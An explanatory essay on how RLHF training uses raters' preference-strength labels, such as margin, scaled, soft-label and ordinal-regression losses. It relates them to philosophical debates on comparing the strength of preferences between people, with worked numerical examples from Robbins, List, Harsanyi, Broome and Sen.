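# Preference-strength labels in reward learning and the comparison of preferences between people

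## What strength labels are and what a utilitarian sum would need from them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgments of the models' answers. Developers use it when people can recognise a good answer but nobody can write down a rule for one. Usually a rater, a person who compares or scores AI responses to produce training data, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Often the rater also chooses a strength label, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better", to show how much better it is.

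Strength labels bear on an old problem in moral philosophy, which is how to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Preference utilitarianism holds that the best option is the one that does most to satisfy the preferences of everyone it affects, with strong preferences counting for more than weak ones. Applying it requires knowing how much each person cares, on a scale that holds for all of them. Strength labels seem to provide this information, which a tally of votes lacks. One rater may write "significantly better" and another "slightly better", and some training methods already convert those words into numbers.

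### From a comparison to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect comparisons from raters and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally they train the language model to produce responses that score higher.

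*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected strength labels for its Llama 2 models. A rater wrote a prompt and saw two responses, which came from different variants of the model so that the pairs would be varied. The rater had to choose one using Meta's criteria, and then marked the choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety.

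The lowest of Meta's four labels covers both small differences and cases where the rater cannot tell. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a paper on training with graded answers, similarly uses its middle level both for responses that seem about equal and for cases where the rater is unsure. Other scales look different but work the same way. Lambert gives a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale, from early work on Anthropic's Claude, that has no midpoint, so the rater has to choose one response.

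Developers usually build the reward model out of a language model. They replace its final layer, which would predict the next word, with one that outputs a single number. To fit those numbers to the raters' choices they mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how choices arise that dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and call r(A) − r(B) the reward gap. The assumption is then

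P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward gap. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison. Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of 2 gives 88 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. The result depends only on the gap, so scores of 103 and 102 give the same 73 percent as 3 and 2.

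Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the response the rater chose. The penalty is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher than the other, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry calculation doesn't use the strength label. The size of the reward gap it produces depends on how reliably one response beats the other. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, the best-fitting gap is about 1, whether all 100 were wavering or 73 firmly wanted A and 27 firmly wanted B. If all 100 notice the same trivial improvement in A and choose it, the best-fitting gap becomes very large. The gap is therefore a poor guide to how strongly raters prefer one response. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to discard the strength labels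 before training and keep only which response won. Meta's team kept them for Llama 2 by using a margin loss, which subtracts a number set by the label from the reward gap.

In the last step, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal end point of this process, where the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. At β = 1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the lower-scoring one by about 2.7, and a gap of 3 multiplies them by about 20. So the finished model's behaviour depends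 on the size of a reward gap as well as its sign. The size matters less in some procedures. In the early rounds of Llama 2 training, Meta sampled several responses to each prompt and trained on the one with the highest score, and only the order of the scores affects which response is chosen.

### Order, size and a common unit

Ordinal information covers only order, for instance that Ana prefers A to B and B to C. Any decreasing numbers record it equally well, such as 3, 2, 1 or 100, 2, 1. Cardinal information also covers the relative size of differences, for instance that the improvement from C to B is worth twice the improvement from B to A. This restricts the choice of numbers much more. Under the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the information stays the same if all of a person's numbers are multiplied by the same positive constant or increased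 or decreased by the same amount. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degree sizes, but if today's rise in temperature was twice yesterday's in Celsius, it was also twice yesterday's in Fahrenheit.

The classical way to measure the relative sizes of a person's differences in utility uses gambles. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert summarises the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If a person's preferences among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, some utility function represents them, and the person always picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. Suppose Ben's utilities are 1 for response A, 2 for response B and 5 for response C. He will be indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of C and otherwise A, since a quarter of 5 plus three quarters of 1 is 2. If his utilities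 are all multiplied by 3, they become 3, 6 and 15, the gamble's expected utility becomes 6, and he is still indifferent. His choices among all other gambles stay the same too. Lambert doubts that raters satisfy the theorem's conditions, because their preferences drift while they work and shift with the framing of the question. But even if Ben were perfectly consistent, his choices would not determine the overall scale of his utilities.

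This causes no problem when Ben's utilities are used alone, but it does when someone adds them to Ana's. A preference-utilitarian sum is the total of how far an option satisfies each affected person's preferences, weighted by preference strength. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only people affected.

| | Response A | Response B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | −1 |
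| Sum | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Ben, multiplied by 3 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Sum with the new numbers for Ben | 6 | 7 | −1 |

If Ana gains 2 from having A instead of B and Ben loses 1, the sum favours A. If we multiply Ben's numbers by 3, he loses 3 and the sum favours B. Ben's preferences are the same in both cases, and we could not tell the two scales apart by observing his choices or gambles.

Adding a constant to one person's numbers does not change which response has the higher total. If Ben gets an extra 10 for both responses, the totals become 14 and 13, and A still leads by 1. Multiplying both people's numbers by 3 also preserves the ranking, with A leading by 3. But using a different multiplier for each person can change the ranking. Unit comparability rules this out by requiring one unit of utility difference to mean the same for everyone, though zero points may differ. One may therefore replace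 each person's utility W with aW + b, where b can vary from person to person but a must be the same for all. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) state in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* that utilitarianism needs cardinal utilities and comparability of gains and losses between people. It does not require comparing Ana's overall well-being with Ben's. The utilities in that paper stand for lifetime well-being, which can differ from what a person prefers, but the arithmetic is the same for strength of preference.

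Counting how often Ben picks B fixes his scale under the Bradley-Terry model only if a given gap produces the same amount of wavering in everybody. On the formula above, Ben picks B 73 percent of the time if his gap in favour of B is 1, and 95 percent of the time if it is 3. But if his choices are three times as noisy as the formula assumes, a gap of 3 also gives 73 percent. The formula measures gaps in units of noise, and whether equal noise means equal caring is a separate question.

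Bare comparisons across a population have the same problem. Halpern and colleagues define the welfare of a response as the average, over raters, of the reward each rater privately attaches to it. They show that one cannot in general tell from the share of raters preferring A to B which of the two has more welfare. For example, if three of five raters prefer A and all five have a stake of 1, A wins the sum by 1. If the two who prefer B have a stake of 5 each instead, A loses by 7. The vote is three to two in both cases, and strength labels are attractive because they could distinguish them.

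Halpern and colleagues describe the standard approach to reward learning as treating raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise in measurements of one underlying quality. If raters are estimating how helpful a response is, a strength label is an estimate of how much better one response is than another, and nobody needs to compare how much Ana cares with how much Ben does. This may well be the right view of a factual question with a checkable answer. But the resulting score is then an estimate of quality, not a preference-utilitarian sum. To get such a sum, one has to read the label as a report of how much the rater, or someone the rater stands for, cares.

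### What the labels would have to show

Reading the labels that way raises the questions of whether they rank one rater's preferences by strength, whether they measure how strong each preference is, and whether they use the same unit for every rater. These questions are easy to confuse, and evidence that answers one can leave the others unanswered.

Strength labels should put a single rater's preferences in order. If Ana marks one pair "significantly better" and another "slightly better", her preference should be stronger on the first pair. Some early evidence supports this. When Touvron and colleagues tested their helpfulness reward model on new helpfulness comparisons, it picked the same response as the rater in 80.7 percent of "significantly better" pairs, 67.5 percent of "better" pairs, 60.9 percent of "slightly better" pairs and 54.7 percent of the rest. Human raters also agreed with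 one another more often on pairs with stronger labels. The labels are therefore not random, but these figures pool many raters, and they track how easy a difference is to see, which is not quite the same as how much it matters. For example, a spelling mistake in one of two otherwise identical answers is easy to see but may matter little.

Adding up preferences requires knowing their sizes as well as their order. Suppose a new version of a language model gives Ana one response that she would call "significantly better" than the old one, and two for which she would call the old response "better". If the three upper labels are scored 1, 2 and 3, the change is a net loss of 1 for her (3 − 4). If they are scored 1, 2 and 6, it is a net gain of 2 (6 − 4). Both scorings respect the order of the labels, and the wording of "significantly better" gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The top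 label also has no upper limit, so it covers both a somewhat clearer explanation and an answer that prevents a medical disaster. More generally, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no training algorithm that uses only ordinal feedback can be sure of selecting the most preferred of the available models, because wins and losses do not show that one prompt was a critical medical question and another was not.

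A common unit is a separate requirement. A cutpoint is the size of difference at which a rater moves from one label to the next. Suppose Ben's cutpoint between "slightly better" and "better" is 1.5, so he calls his difference of 1 "slightly better". If we multiply his utilities by 3, as before, and his cutpoints by the same factor, his difference becomes 3 and this cutpoint becomes 4.5. He still writes "slightly better", and his labels on all other pairs stay the same too. So if Ana writes "significantly better" about A and Ben writes "slightly better" about B, the labels are the same whether the sum favours her or him. To tell which it favours, we need some reason from outside the labels to think that Ana and Ben put their cutpoints in the same places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about voting systems in which people grade the candidates. Some voters are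 tougher graders than others, so a grade of A from one voter need not be a stronger signal than a grade of B from another.

Shared cutpoints would help even if we didn't know how large a difference each label stood for. If Ana and Ben used the labels alike, her "significantly better" would outweigh his "slightly better", and that would settle the sum in a conflict between just the two of them. If a second person agreed with Ben, also at "slightly better", the sum would depend on whether a significant difference is more than twice a slight one. A finer scale would help with sizes but would not give raters a common unit. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a method that replaces the labels with a slider from −1 to 1, which lets a rater report that one difference is exactly half another. Ana's 0.8 and Ben's 0.4 would still each be a fraction of a range that each of them had set privately.

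## Philosophical arguments about comparing strength of preference between people

Economists have argued about the difficulty with Ana's and Ben's private scales since the nineteenth century. They disagree about whether anyone can make an interpersonal comparison, which is a statement that compares one person's utility or strength of preference with another's. Much of the argument is about evidence, but some of it is about what "strength" means. The meaning also matters for strength labels, because a rater who writes "significantly better" could mean several different things.

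### Robbins on what observation can show

The economist Lionel Robbins gave the sceptical argument its best-known form. He wrote in 1932, "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) uses this line to introduce the orthodox view among economists.

1. A claim belongs to economic science only if observation or introspection could support it.
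2. Observing Ana's and Ben's choices shows how each of them ranks the options.
3. Introspection shows Ana her own satisfaction and shows Ben his.
4. Neither method sets Ana's satisfaction against Ben's.

Therefore, "Ana gains more than Ben loses" is not a scientific claim, and someone who relies on it to recommend a policy is making a value judgment.

Robbins did not think people should stop making such judgments. In his 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he described the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod as "very slender". He retold a story in which an official in India explained utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin, who replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable standing nearby. Robbins had no sympathy for this claim, but he thought no demonstration could prove the Brahmin wrong. He treated people as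 equally capable of satisfaction because he thought it right to do so.

Many economists tried to judge policies without comparing utilities between people. *Values in Economic Science* dates this change to 1939 and the birth of the "New Welfare Economics", whose main test was whether the people who gained from a policy could compensate those who lost. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, object that this test still compares people, because it assumes that an extra dollar does as much good for a rich person as for a poor one. Strength labels carry the same risk, because a developer who scores everybody's "significantly better" as 3 has made an interpersonal comparison if anyone later reads the total as a sum of preference strengths.

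### List on evidence and indeterminacy

Robbins's argument is about what evidence can establish. List points out that comparisons might still be possible even if evidence alone cannot settle them. To see how much evidence could establish, List imagines having much more of it than anyone has.

Even complete knowledge of people's rankings and of their choices among gambles would leave each person's overall scale open, as with Ben's multiplier of 3 in the earlier example. Now suppose we can also observe some signal that grows with the size of a utility difference. List's examples include facial expressions, heartbeat, neural activity and what people say. Write g for the signal and u for utility. Evidence of this kind fixes a common unit if

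g(person i, x over y) = ψ(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y))

where ψ is an increasing function that is the same for everybody. Two people who give the same signal then have the same utility difference, and we cannot multiply Ben's utilities by 10 without doing the same to Ana's. That is unit comparability. A strength label is a coarse verbal signal of this type, and for labels the condition amounts to saying that all raters share their cutpoints.

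But we don't observe that ψ is the same for everyone. As with Ben's cutpoints earlier, we can multiply his utilities by 10 and suppose that he shows only a tenth as much of what he feels, and every observation stays the same. List quotes the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who made the same point when he wrote that one mind could be a thousand times more susceptible than another, but that nobody would ever find out if this were true in every direction.

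List distinguishes two conclusions we might draw from this. A comparison is underdetermined if the evidence fits several incompatible answers. It is indeterminate if there is also no fact about which answer is right. He borrows the contrast from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who imagined hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. "Rabbit" fits the evidence, but so does "undetached rabbit part", if we adjust the translation of other sentences to match. Quine thought that no fact decides between the two. People still translate successfully because they keep to simple schemes and long-standing conventions. List argues that interpersonal comparisons could work like this. Even if they are indeterminate, we can make them without being arbitrary if we accept something beyond the evidence.

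One candidate is the assumption that ψ is the same for everyone. A realist accepts it as a truth about people, perhaps because utility depends on brain states in the same way in everyone. A pragmatist accepts it as good method, which is how the economist John Harsanyi defended it in 1955. He argued that if two people behave alike in every relevant respect, a hidden difference between them is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". A sceptic can reply, in the philosopher Donald Davidson's words, that "there is no scientific reason to postulate anything at all".

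The other candidate is a moral stipulation that moving between two particular states, such as from deprivation to plenty, counts equally for everyone. Suppose we work out each person's scale from their gambles, and that move measures 10 on Ana's scale and 30 on Ben's. Then one of Ana's units counts as much as three of Ben's. This method needs no signals, but it requires agreement on which two states to use.

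Suppose Ben labels many pairs "slightly better", while Ana labels the same pairs "significantly better". The pragmatic argument gives little help, because it covers people who behave alike, and Ana and Ben label the pairs differently. Ana may care more, or she may use strong words more freely. Neither explanation is simpler, and List recommends the sameness assumption only where the evidence permits it.

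### Harsanyi on imagining another person's position

Harsanyi thought that knowledge of other people could help us compare the strength of their preferences. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), he starts with the example of having a Mozart concert ticket he can't use and wanting to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. To choose, he has to imagine each friend's evening with that friend's tastes instead of his own. He developed the idea in works from 1955 and 1977, and the argument has four steps.

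1. People in the same position get different utility from it because their personal characteristics differ.
2. Those characteristics have causes, such as genes, education and experience.
3. The psychological laws that lead from position and characteristics to utility are the same for everyone.
4. So one function V gives every person's utility, and anyone who knew V could compare people by it.

In Harsanyi's account, person i's utility is Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ), where Aᵢ is i's position and Rᵢ lists the characteristics that explain i's tastes. He calls V an extended utility function and treats it as a basis for comparing both levels of utility and differences in utility. His separate aggregation theorem derives a weighted sum of utilities from conditions on choice under risk, but it does not supply the common unit needed to compare utilities between people.

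Harsanyi admits that we know little about the true form of V and will often make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds. He also says we may sometimes be unable to judge at all. For example, some people say they greatly enjoy an esoteric form of abstract art that does not move him, and he may have no way to tell whether they do or are deceiving themselves. But he thinks such cases are rare in practice, and that a judgment can be mistaken without being meaningless. Coakley's *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good* similarly treats comparison as a question about which beliefs we can justify.

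Step 4 matters more to the argument than the mistakes do. We might use psychological laws to work out exactly which preferences Ana's and Ben's upbringings each produced, without knowing how to put the two sets on one scale.

### Broome's objection

The philosopher John Broome identified an error in the move from shared laws to shared preferences. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, explains it with a person whose taste for comfort grows with age. Suppose this utility function represents the person's preferences:

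U = (t/100) × log(comfort) + (1 − t/100) × log(excitement)

Here t is the person's age. Comfort and excitement are objects of preference, meaning the person ranks different amounts of them. Age is a cause of preference because it determines how much weight comfort gets. The function contains no information about whether the person likes being old.

For example, let comfort be 100 and excitement 10, and take logarithms to base 10. U is then 1.2 at age 20 and 1.5 at age 50, so the person seems better off at 50. If we divide U by t/100, the new function represents exactly the same preferences between comfort and excitement at every age. But the division multiplies the value at age 20 by 5 and the value at age 50 by 2, giving 6 and 3, so the person now seems better off at 20.

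If we replace one person at two ages with two people of different ages, we return to the problem of Ana's and Ben's multipliers. A single causal function can predict everyone's choices perfectly without determining how one person's numbers compare with another's. Harsanyi's V would have a common unit only if we already had a reason to choose one version of it over all the others.

Harsanyi's argument also depends on everyone ranking extended alternatives in the same way. An extended alternative is a way of life together with the personal characteristics of whoever lives it, such as a banker's life with a banker's tastes. Harsanyi held that everyone will agree on the ranking once we include the causes of people's tastes in the description. Broome offers himself as a counterexample. He prefers an academic's life with an academic's values to a financial adviser's life with a financial adviser's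 values, because he values contributing to knowledge. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. He knows he would value other things if he were a financial adviser, but his present values still shape his ranking.

Broome also considers a different argument for agreement. If he took on all of another person's characteristics, nothing of him would remain, so that life would be exactly as good for him as it is for the other person. The answer has to be the same whoever asks the question. Broome accepts this, but denies that his preferences have to follow it. He has no doubt that we can compare people's well-being, but he thinks we must base the comparison on something other than their preferences.

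### Extended preferences after Broome

Greaves and Lederman defend part of Harsanyi's programme. Some critics had doubted that it makes sense for Ana to prefer being Ben, since Ana could not possibly be Ben. Greaves and Lederman reply that people often prefer things they know to be false, as when a sick person would rather be well. They describe an extended alternative as a possible world paired with a person in it, and Ana can rank such pairs without confusion about who she is.

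They agree with Broome that people's extended preferences differ, and ask whether one could combine the different rankings into a single ordering of well-being. Their companion paper, *Aggregating extended preferences*, shows that combining them runs into a problem like the one in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. They recommend giving up Arrow's requirement that the combined ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two.

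Even a good rule for combining rankings leaves a further problem. Suppose Ana and Ben each prefer response A to response B. Suppose also that everyone would rather be Ana with B than Ben with A, and Ben with B than Ana with A. Each person's ranking can be consistent. Ana's, from best to worst, could be Ben with B, Ana with A, Ana with B, Ben with A. But a theory that respects both people's preferences about their own lives and unanimous preferences has to accept all of the following.

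- Ana with A is better off than Ana with B, because Ana prefers it.
- Ana with B is better off than Ben with A, because everyone prefers it.
- Ben with A is better off than Ben with B, because Ben prefers it.
- Ben with B is better off than Ana with A, because everyone prefers it.

The ranking is circular. The natural fix is to say that rational people must share Ben's preferences about his own life, which rules out Ana's ranking. Greaves and Lederman see no good reason to believe this. An academic named Olga might think so little of a banker's values that she would want them to go unsatisfied if she came to hold them.

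If Olga's attitude is rational, extended preferences can conflict with the idea Harsanyi's followers wanted to save, that a person's life goes better when it satisfies that person's own preferences. They could reply that rational people must follow the facts about who is better off, wherever such facts exist. But then if even one rational person in a country thinks education makes life worse, there is no longer a fact that an educated life is better than someone else's otherwise similar life with less education. They could go further and require rational people to agree about everything. The account would then be circular, because it would explain which preferences are rational by what is better, and what is better by which preferences are rational.

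These arguments count against one way of building a common scale, but leave open whether strength of preference can be compared more directly. Davidson, for example, thought that we naturally compare other people's beliefs and desires with our own whenever we interpret their behaviour. Gandjour (2024) explains in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* that this involves projecting some of our own states of mind onto them.

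### What "strength" could mean

*Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* points out that one has to decide what to compare before asking whether comparisons are possible. Philosophers often distinguish preferences from desires. A preference is for one thing over another, while a desire is for a single thing and can be strong or weak in itself. If Ana prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, we cannot tell from her ranking alone whether she wants any of them badly.

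Barrett (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, argues that the distinction between preferences and desires is key to the problem. He sees a serious conceptual difficulty in comparing how far two people's preferences are satisfied, and finds that no existing solution yields objective comparisons. He argues that comparing how far their desires are satisfied avoids this difficulty. He claims only that we can make a limited range of objective comparisons of desire satisfaction, but is optimistic about extending that range.

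Comparing the strength of people's desires would not be enough to tell us how well off they are. In *Subjectivism and Degrees of Well-Being*, Barrett responds to critics who accept his move to desires but deny that any such theory can explain how satisfied and frustrated desires add up to a degree of well-being. For example, suppose Ana has ten desires, Ben has one, and all eleven are equally strong. If we satisfy one desire for each of them, they gain the same amount, but Ana gets a tenth of what she wants and Ben gets everything he wants. A preference utilitarian has to choose whether to count the absolute gain or the share, even after measuring every strength correctly.

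Preference strength could mean several things. One is felt intensity, or how strong a wish feels to the person who has it. Facial expressions and verbal reports give some evidence of felt intensity, and List's condition specifies what we would have to assume to compare it between people. Felt intensity also differs from the satisfaction that follows. The economist Arthur Pigou noted in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* that an intense desire does not always bring proportionate satisfaction when it is met. Adding up preference strengths can therefore favour a different option than adding up satisfactions.

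Strength could also be motivational force, meaning how much a wish moves someone to act. This is easier to observe, but we observe only that one motive outweighs another in the same person. If Ben will walk two miles for a book and Ana will walk only one, Ben may want the book more, or he may mind walking less. People can also feel a strong pull towards things they barely enjoy. Pigou quotes the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who did not judge pleasures greater or smaller in exact proportion to their influence on the will.

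Strength could also be measured by position in a person's own ranking, which is one of two alternatives to extended preferences that Greaves and Lederman suggest. This method numbers each person's options from the bottom up and takes the difference between two options' numbers as the strength of the preference. If Ana puts A fifth and B third, while Ben puts B fourth and A third, her preference for A counts for 2 and his for B counts for 1. The numbers are fully comparable between people, but they depend on which options are on the list. If three new responses are added, and Ben places them between A and B while Ana places them at the top, Ben's preference counts for 4 and Ana's still counts for 2, although neither has changed their mind about A and B. Daniel Hausman's related rule makes people comparable by equalising their ranges, giving everyone's best option 1 and worst option 0.

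Greaves and Lederman's other suggestion is to treat strength of preference as a basic fact about people. On this view, Ana prefers A to B to some degree, and that degree can be compared with the degree to which Ben prefers B to A. They point out that people make such comparisons in everyday talk, for instance when they call one child keener than another on a second scoop of ice cream. They also say that the view needs much more work. It fits strength labels better than the alternatives do, because a label is about a pair of responses and adding up preferences requires the size of the difference between them. But even if there is a comparable quantity, raters' labels might not measure it accurately.

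### Sen on partial comparability

Comparisons between people can be partial, as Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), though most of these arguments treat comparison as all or nothing. In his example, we can say that Nero's gain from the burning of Rome did not outweigh the losses of all the other Romans, without knowing exactly how Nero's units of utility compare with anyone else's.

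Sen considers every exchange rate between people's units that we cannot rule out. One option ranks above another if its total is higher at all of those rates. If which total is higher depends on the rate, the two options stay unranked. A single possible rate gives the complete utilitarian ranking, while allowing every positive rate ranks one option above another only if nobody loses and somebody gains. An intermediate range gives a partial ranking, and narrowing the range can add rankings but never reverse them.

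We can add a third response, C, to the example of Ana and Ben. Suppose one unit of Ben's utility is worth w units of Ana's, and we know only that w is between 0.5 and 3. The total for each response is Ana's utility plus w times Ben's.

| | Ana | Ben | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 2 | Total at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 5 | 6 |
| Response B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
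| Response C | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

We cannot rank A against B, because A has the higher total when w is below 2 and B has the higher total when w is above 2. But C has the highest total throughout the range. We could not have learned this from a vote, since Ana ranks C first and Ben ranks it last. If we only need to choose the best response, we don't need to know the exact rate in this case.

### What a rating would need before it could enter a sum

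Robbins would accept adding different people's ratings together once someone had openly made a value judgment about how to compare them, for instance that every rater's "significantly better" counts equally. More data about the raters could inform that judgment but not replace it.

On List's account, the sameness assumption would be enough to compare strength of preference between people, provided that raters with equal differences in utility chose equal labels. His moral route would instead require a pair of outcomes that everyone rates and whose difference we agree to count equally for all. Ordinary comparison data isn't designed to include such a pair.

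On Harsanyi's view, it would matter who gave the rating. Someone who knows that Ben grades sparingly can read his "slightly better" differently from Ana's. Reward training that treats raters as interchangeable discards this information. On Broome's view, the rating would have to be evidence of how good a response is for someone, by a standard that does not come from preferences. The total would then measure well-being.

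On Barrett's view, people would need to rate how much they want each response. A label that compares two responses is weak evidence of this, because Ana may badly want both and find one only slightly better. Greaves and Lederman suggest that strength of preference might instead be a basic fact. If so, a comparative label is the right kind, and it only needs to reflect that strength in the same way for everyone.

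Sen's approach requires the least from a rating, which only has to narrow the exchange rate enough to settle the choice. Suppose Ana's labels and gambles show that she moves from "slightly better" to "better" somewhere between 2 and 3 of her own units, and Ben's show that he does so between 1 and 4 of his. If they share this cutpoint, 4 of Ben's units could match as few as 2 of Ana's, or 1 of his could match as many as 3 of hers. One of his units then equals between 0.5 and 3 of hers, which is the range in the table, and C comes out best. But if Ben's cutpoint could be anywhere from half to twice the size of Ana's, the range widens to between 0.25 and 6. At a rate of 6, the totals are 9 for A, 13 for B and 8 for C, and across the wider range we can no longer rank any of the three responses against another.

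## What the training losses assume about raters

Developers who train on strength labels have to put every rater's labels on one scale, though they rarely describe this as comparing people. They do it in the loss, the formula for the penalty that training is meant to reduce. Several losses exist, and each depends on a different assumption about what a rater means by "better" or "significantly better".

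Δ is the reward gap, the score of the response the rater chose minus the score of the other, and σ is the logistic function. The ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty is −log σ(Δ). The size of its slope, 1 − σ(Δ), measures how hard one comparison pushes the two scores apart during training. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3.

### Four ways to use a strength label

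If m is the number that the strength label sets, Meta's margin loss for Llama 2 is

penalty = −log σ(Δ − m)

*Beyond Binary Preferences* lists one set of margins that Meta tried: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the lowest label. Touvron and colleagues wanted the reward model to score responses further apart when they differ more. When the preferred response leads by 1, a margin of 3 raises the push to widen the gap from 0.27 to 0.88, because the formula subtracts the margin from the lead and treats the response as 2 behind.

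Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the number outside the logarithm. Their paper describes a set of comparisons that the chip company Nvidia released, with labels from "slightly better" (m = 1) through "better" (2) to "much better" (3). Their scaled loss is

penalty = −m log σ(Δ)

This multiplies the ordinary push by m, so the strongest label gives 3 × 0.27 = 0.81 at a gap of 1. A pair labelled "much better" has the same effect as three copies of a pair labelled "slightly better". Wang and colleagues describe the method as a kind of repeated sampling.

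The margin loss and the scaled loss push about equally hard when the response rated "much better" is 1 point ahead, but they treat large mistakes differently. If that response is 3 points behind, the penalty is 9.1 under the scaled loss and 6.0 under the margin loss. If it is 1 point ahead, the penalty is 0.94 under the scaled loss and 2.13 under the margin loss. Wang and colleagues worry that such a high margin penalty on a correctly ordered pair could push the model away from correct predictions.

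Apple's method uses soft labels. Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, give each strength label a target probability p: 0.95 for "significantly better", 0.85 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better". The penalty is

penalty = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

The push is now p − σ(Δ). At a gap of 1, it is 0.95 − 0.73 = 0.22 for the strongest label, which is less than the ordinary Bradley-Terry push. It is 0.02 for "slightly better" and −0.08 for "negligibly better", and the negative push moves the two scores closer together. Apple described a similar set-up for its next models in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025).

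A soft label converts how strongly a rater prefers a response into how reliably the rater would choose it. On Apple's scale, a rating of "significantly better" is treated as a 95 percent chance that the rater prefers that response. Other researchers obtain soft labels by counting raters. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a label of 0.7 can mean that 70 percent of the raters chose the response. A reader cannot tell from the loss formula alone whether a number near 0.7 came from one rater with a weak preference or from ten raters with strong preferences who split seven to three.

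*Beyond Binary Preferences* replaces hand-picked numbers with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The method supposes that a rater perceives the reward gap plus some random noise, and chooses the label according to which cutpoints the result falls between. The probability of a label is

P(label) = σ(upper cutpoint − Δ) − σ(lower cutpoint − Δ)

The penalty is minus the logarithm of this probability. Training adjusts the cutpoints together with the reward model, so the developer doesn't have to decide in advance how much more "better" means than "slightly better". Suppose training puts the cutpoints around "better" at 1 and 2. The penalty for that label is then lowest at a gap of 1.5, halfway between them. The strongest label has no upper cutpoint, so its probability here is σ(Δ − 2), and its penalty is the same as a margin loss with a margin of 2. The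 push for this label at a gap of 1 is 0.73.

Under the margin loss, the strongest label can naturally be read as a report that the perceived difference exceeded the margin. This reading fits the weaker labels less well, because a rater who chooses "slightly better" is reporting that the difference is both positive and small, and the margin loss uses only the lower limit. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the margin loss from the chance that the difference exceeds a threshold, but warn against equating that event with the choice of a label.

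All four treatments have versions for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and these versions make the same assumptions about raters. The score of a response becomes β × log(p / p₀), where p is the probability that the language model gives the response during training and p₀ is the probability it gave before training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* shows that ordinal regression works with this score in place of the reward. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, do the same for soft labels, and Khorasani and colleagues for margins.

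### A margin is not a target

The margin loss on a single pair keeps falling as the reward gap grows, even past the margin. With a margin of 3, a gap of 3 gives a loss of 0.69 and a gradient of magnitude 0.5. A gap of 5 gives about 0.13 and 0.12, and neither ever reaches zero. A larger margin raises the gap at which the gradient becomes small, but it doesn't set a target gap. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training and the scaled loss also have no best gap for a single pair.

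Soft labels do set a target for the reward gap Δ. The push p − σ(Δ) is zero when Δ = log(p / (1 − p)) and negative when Δ is larger.

| Treatment of the strongest label | Push at a gap of 1 | Push at a gap of 3 | Gap with the lowest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 0.27 | 0.05 | none |
| Margin of 3 | 0.88 | 0.50 | none |
| Weight of 3 | 0.81 | 0.14 | none |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.22 | just below 0 | 2.94 |
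| Ordinal regression, top cutpoint at 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | none |

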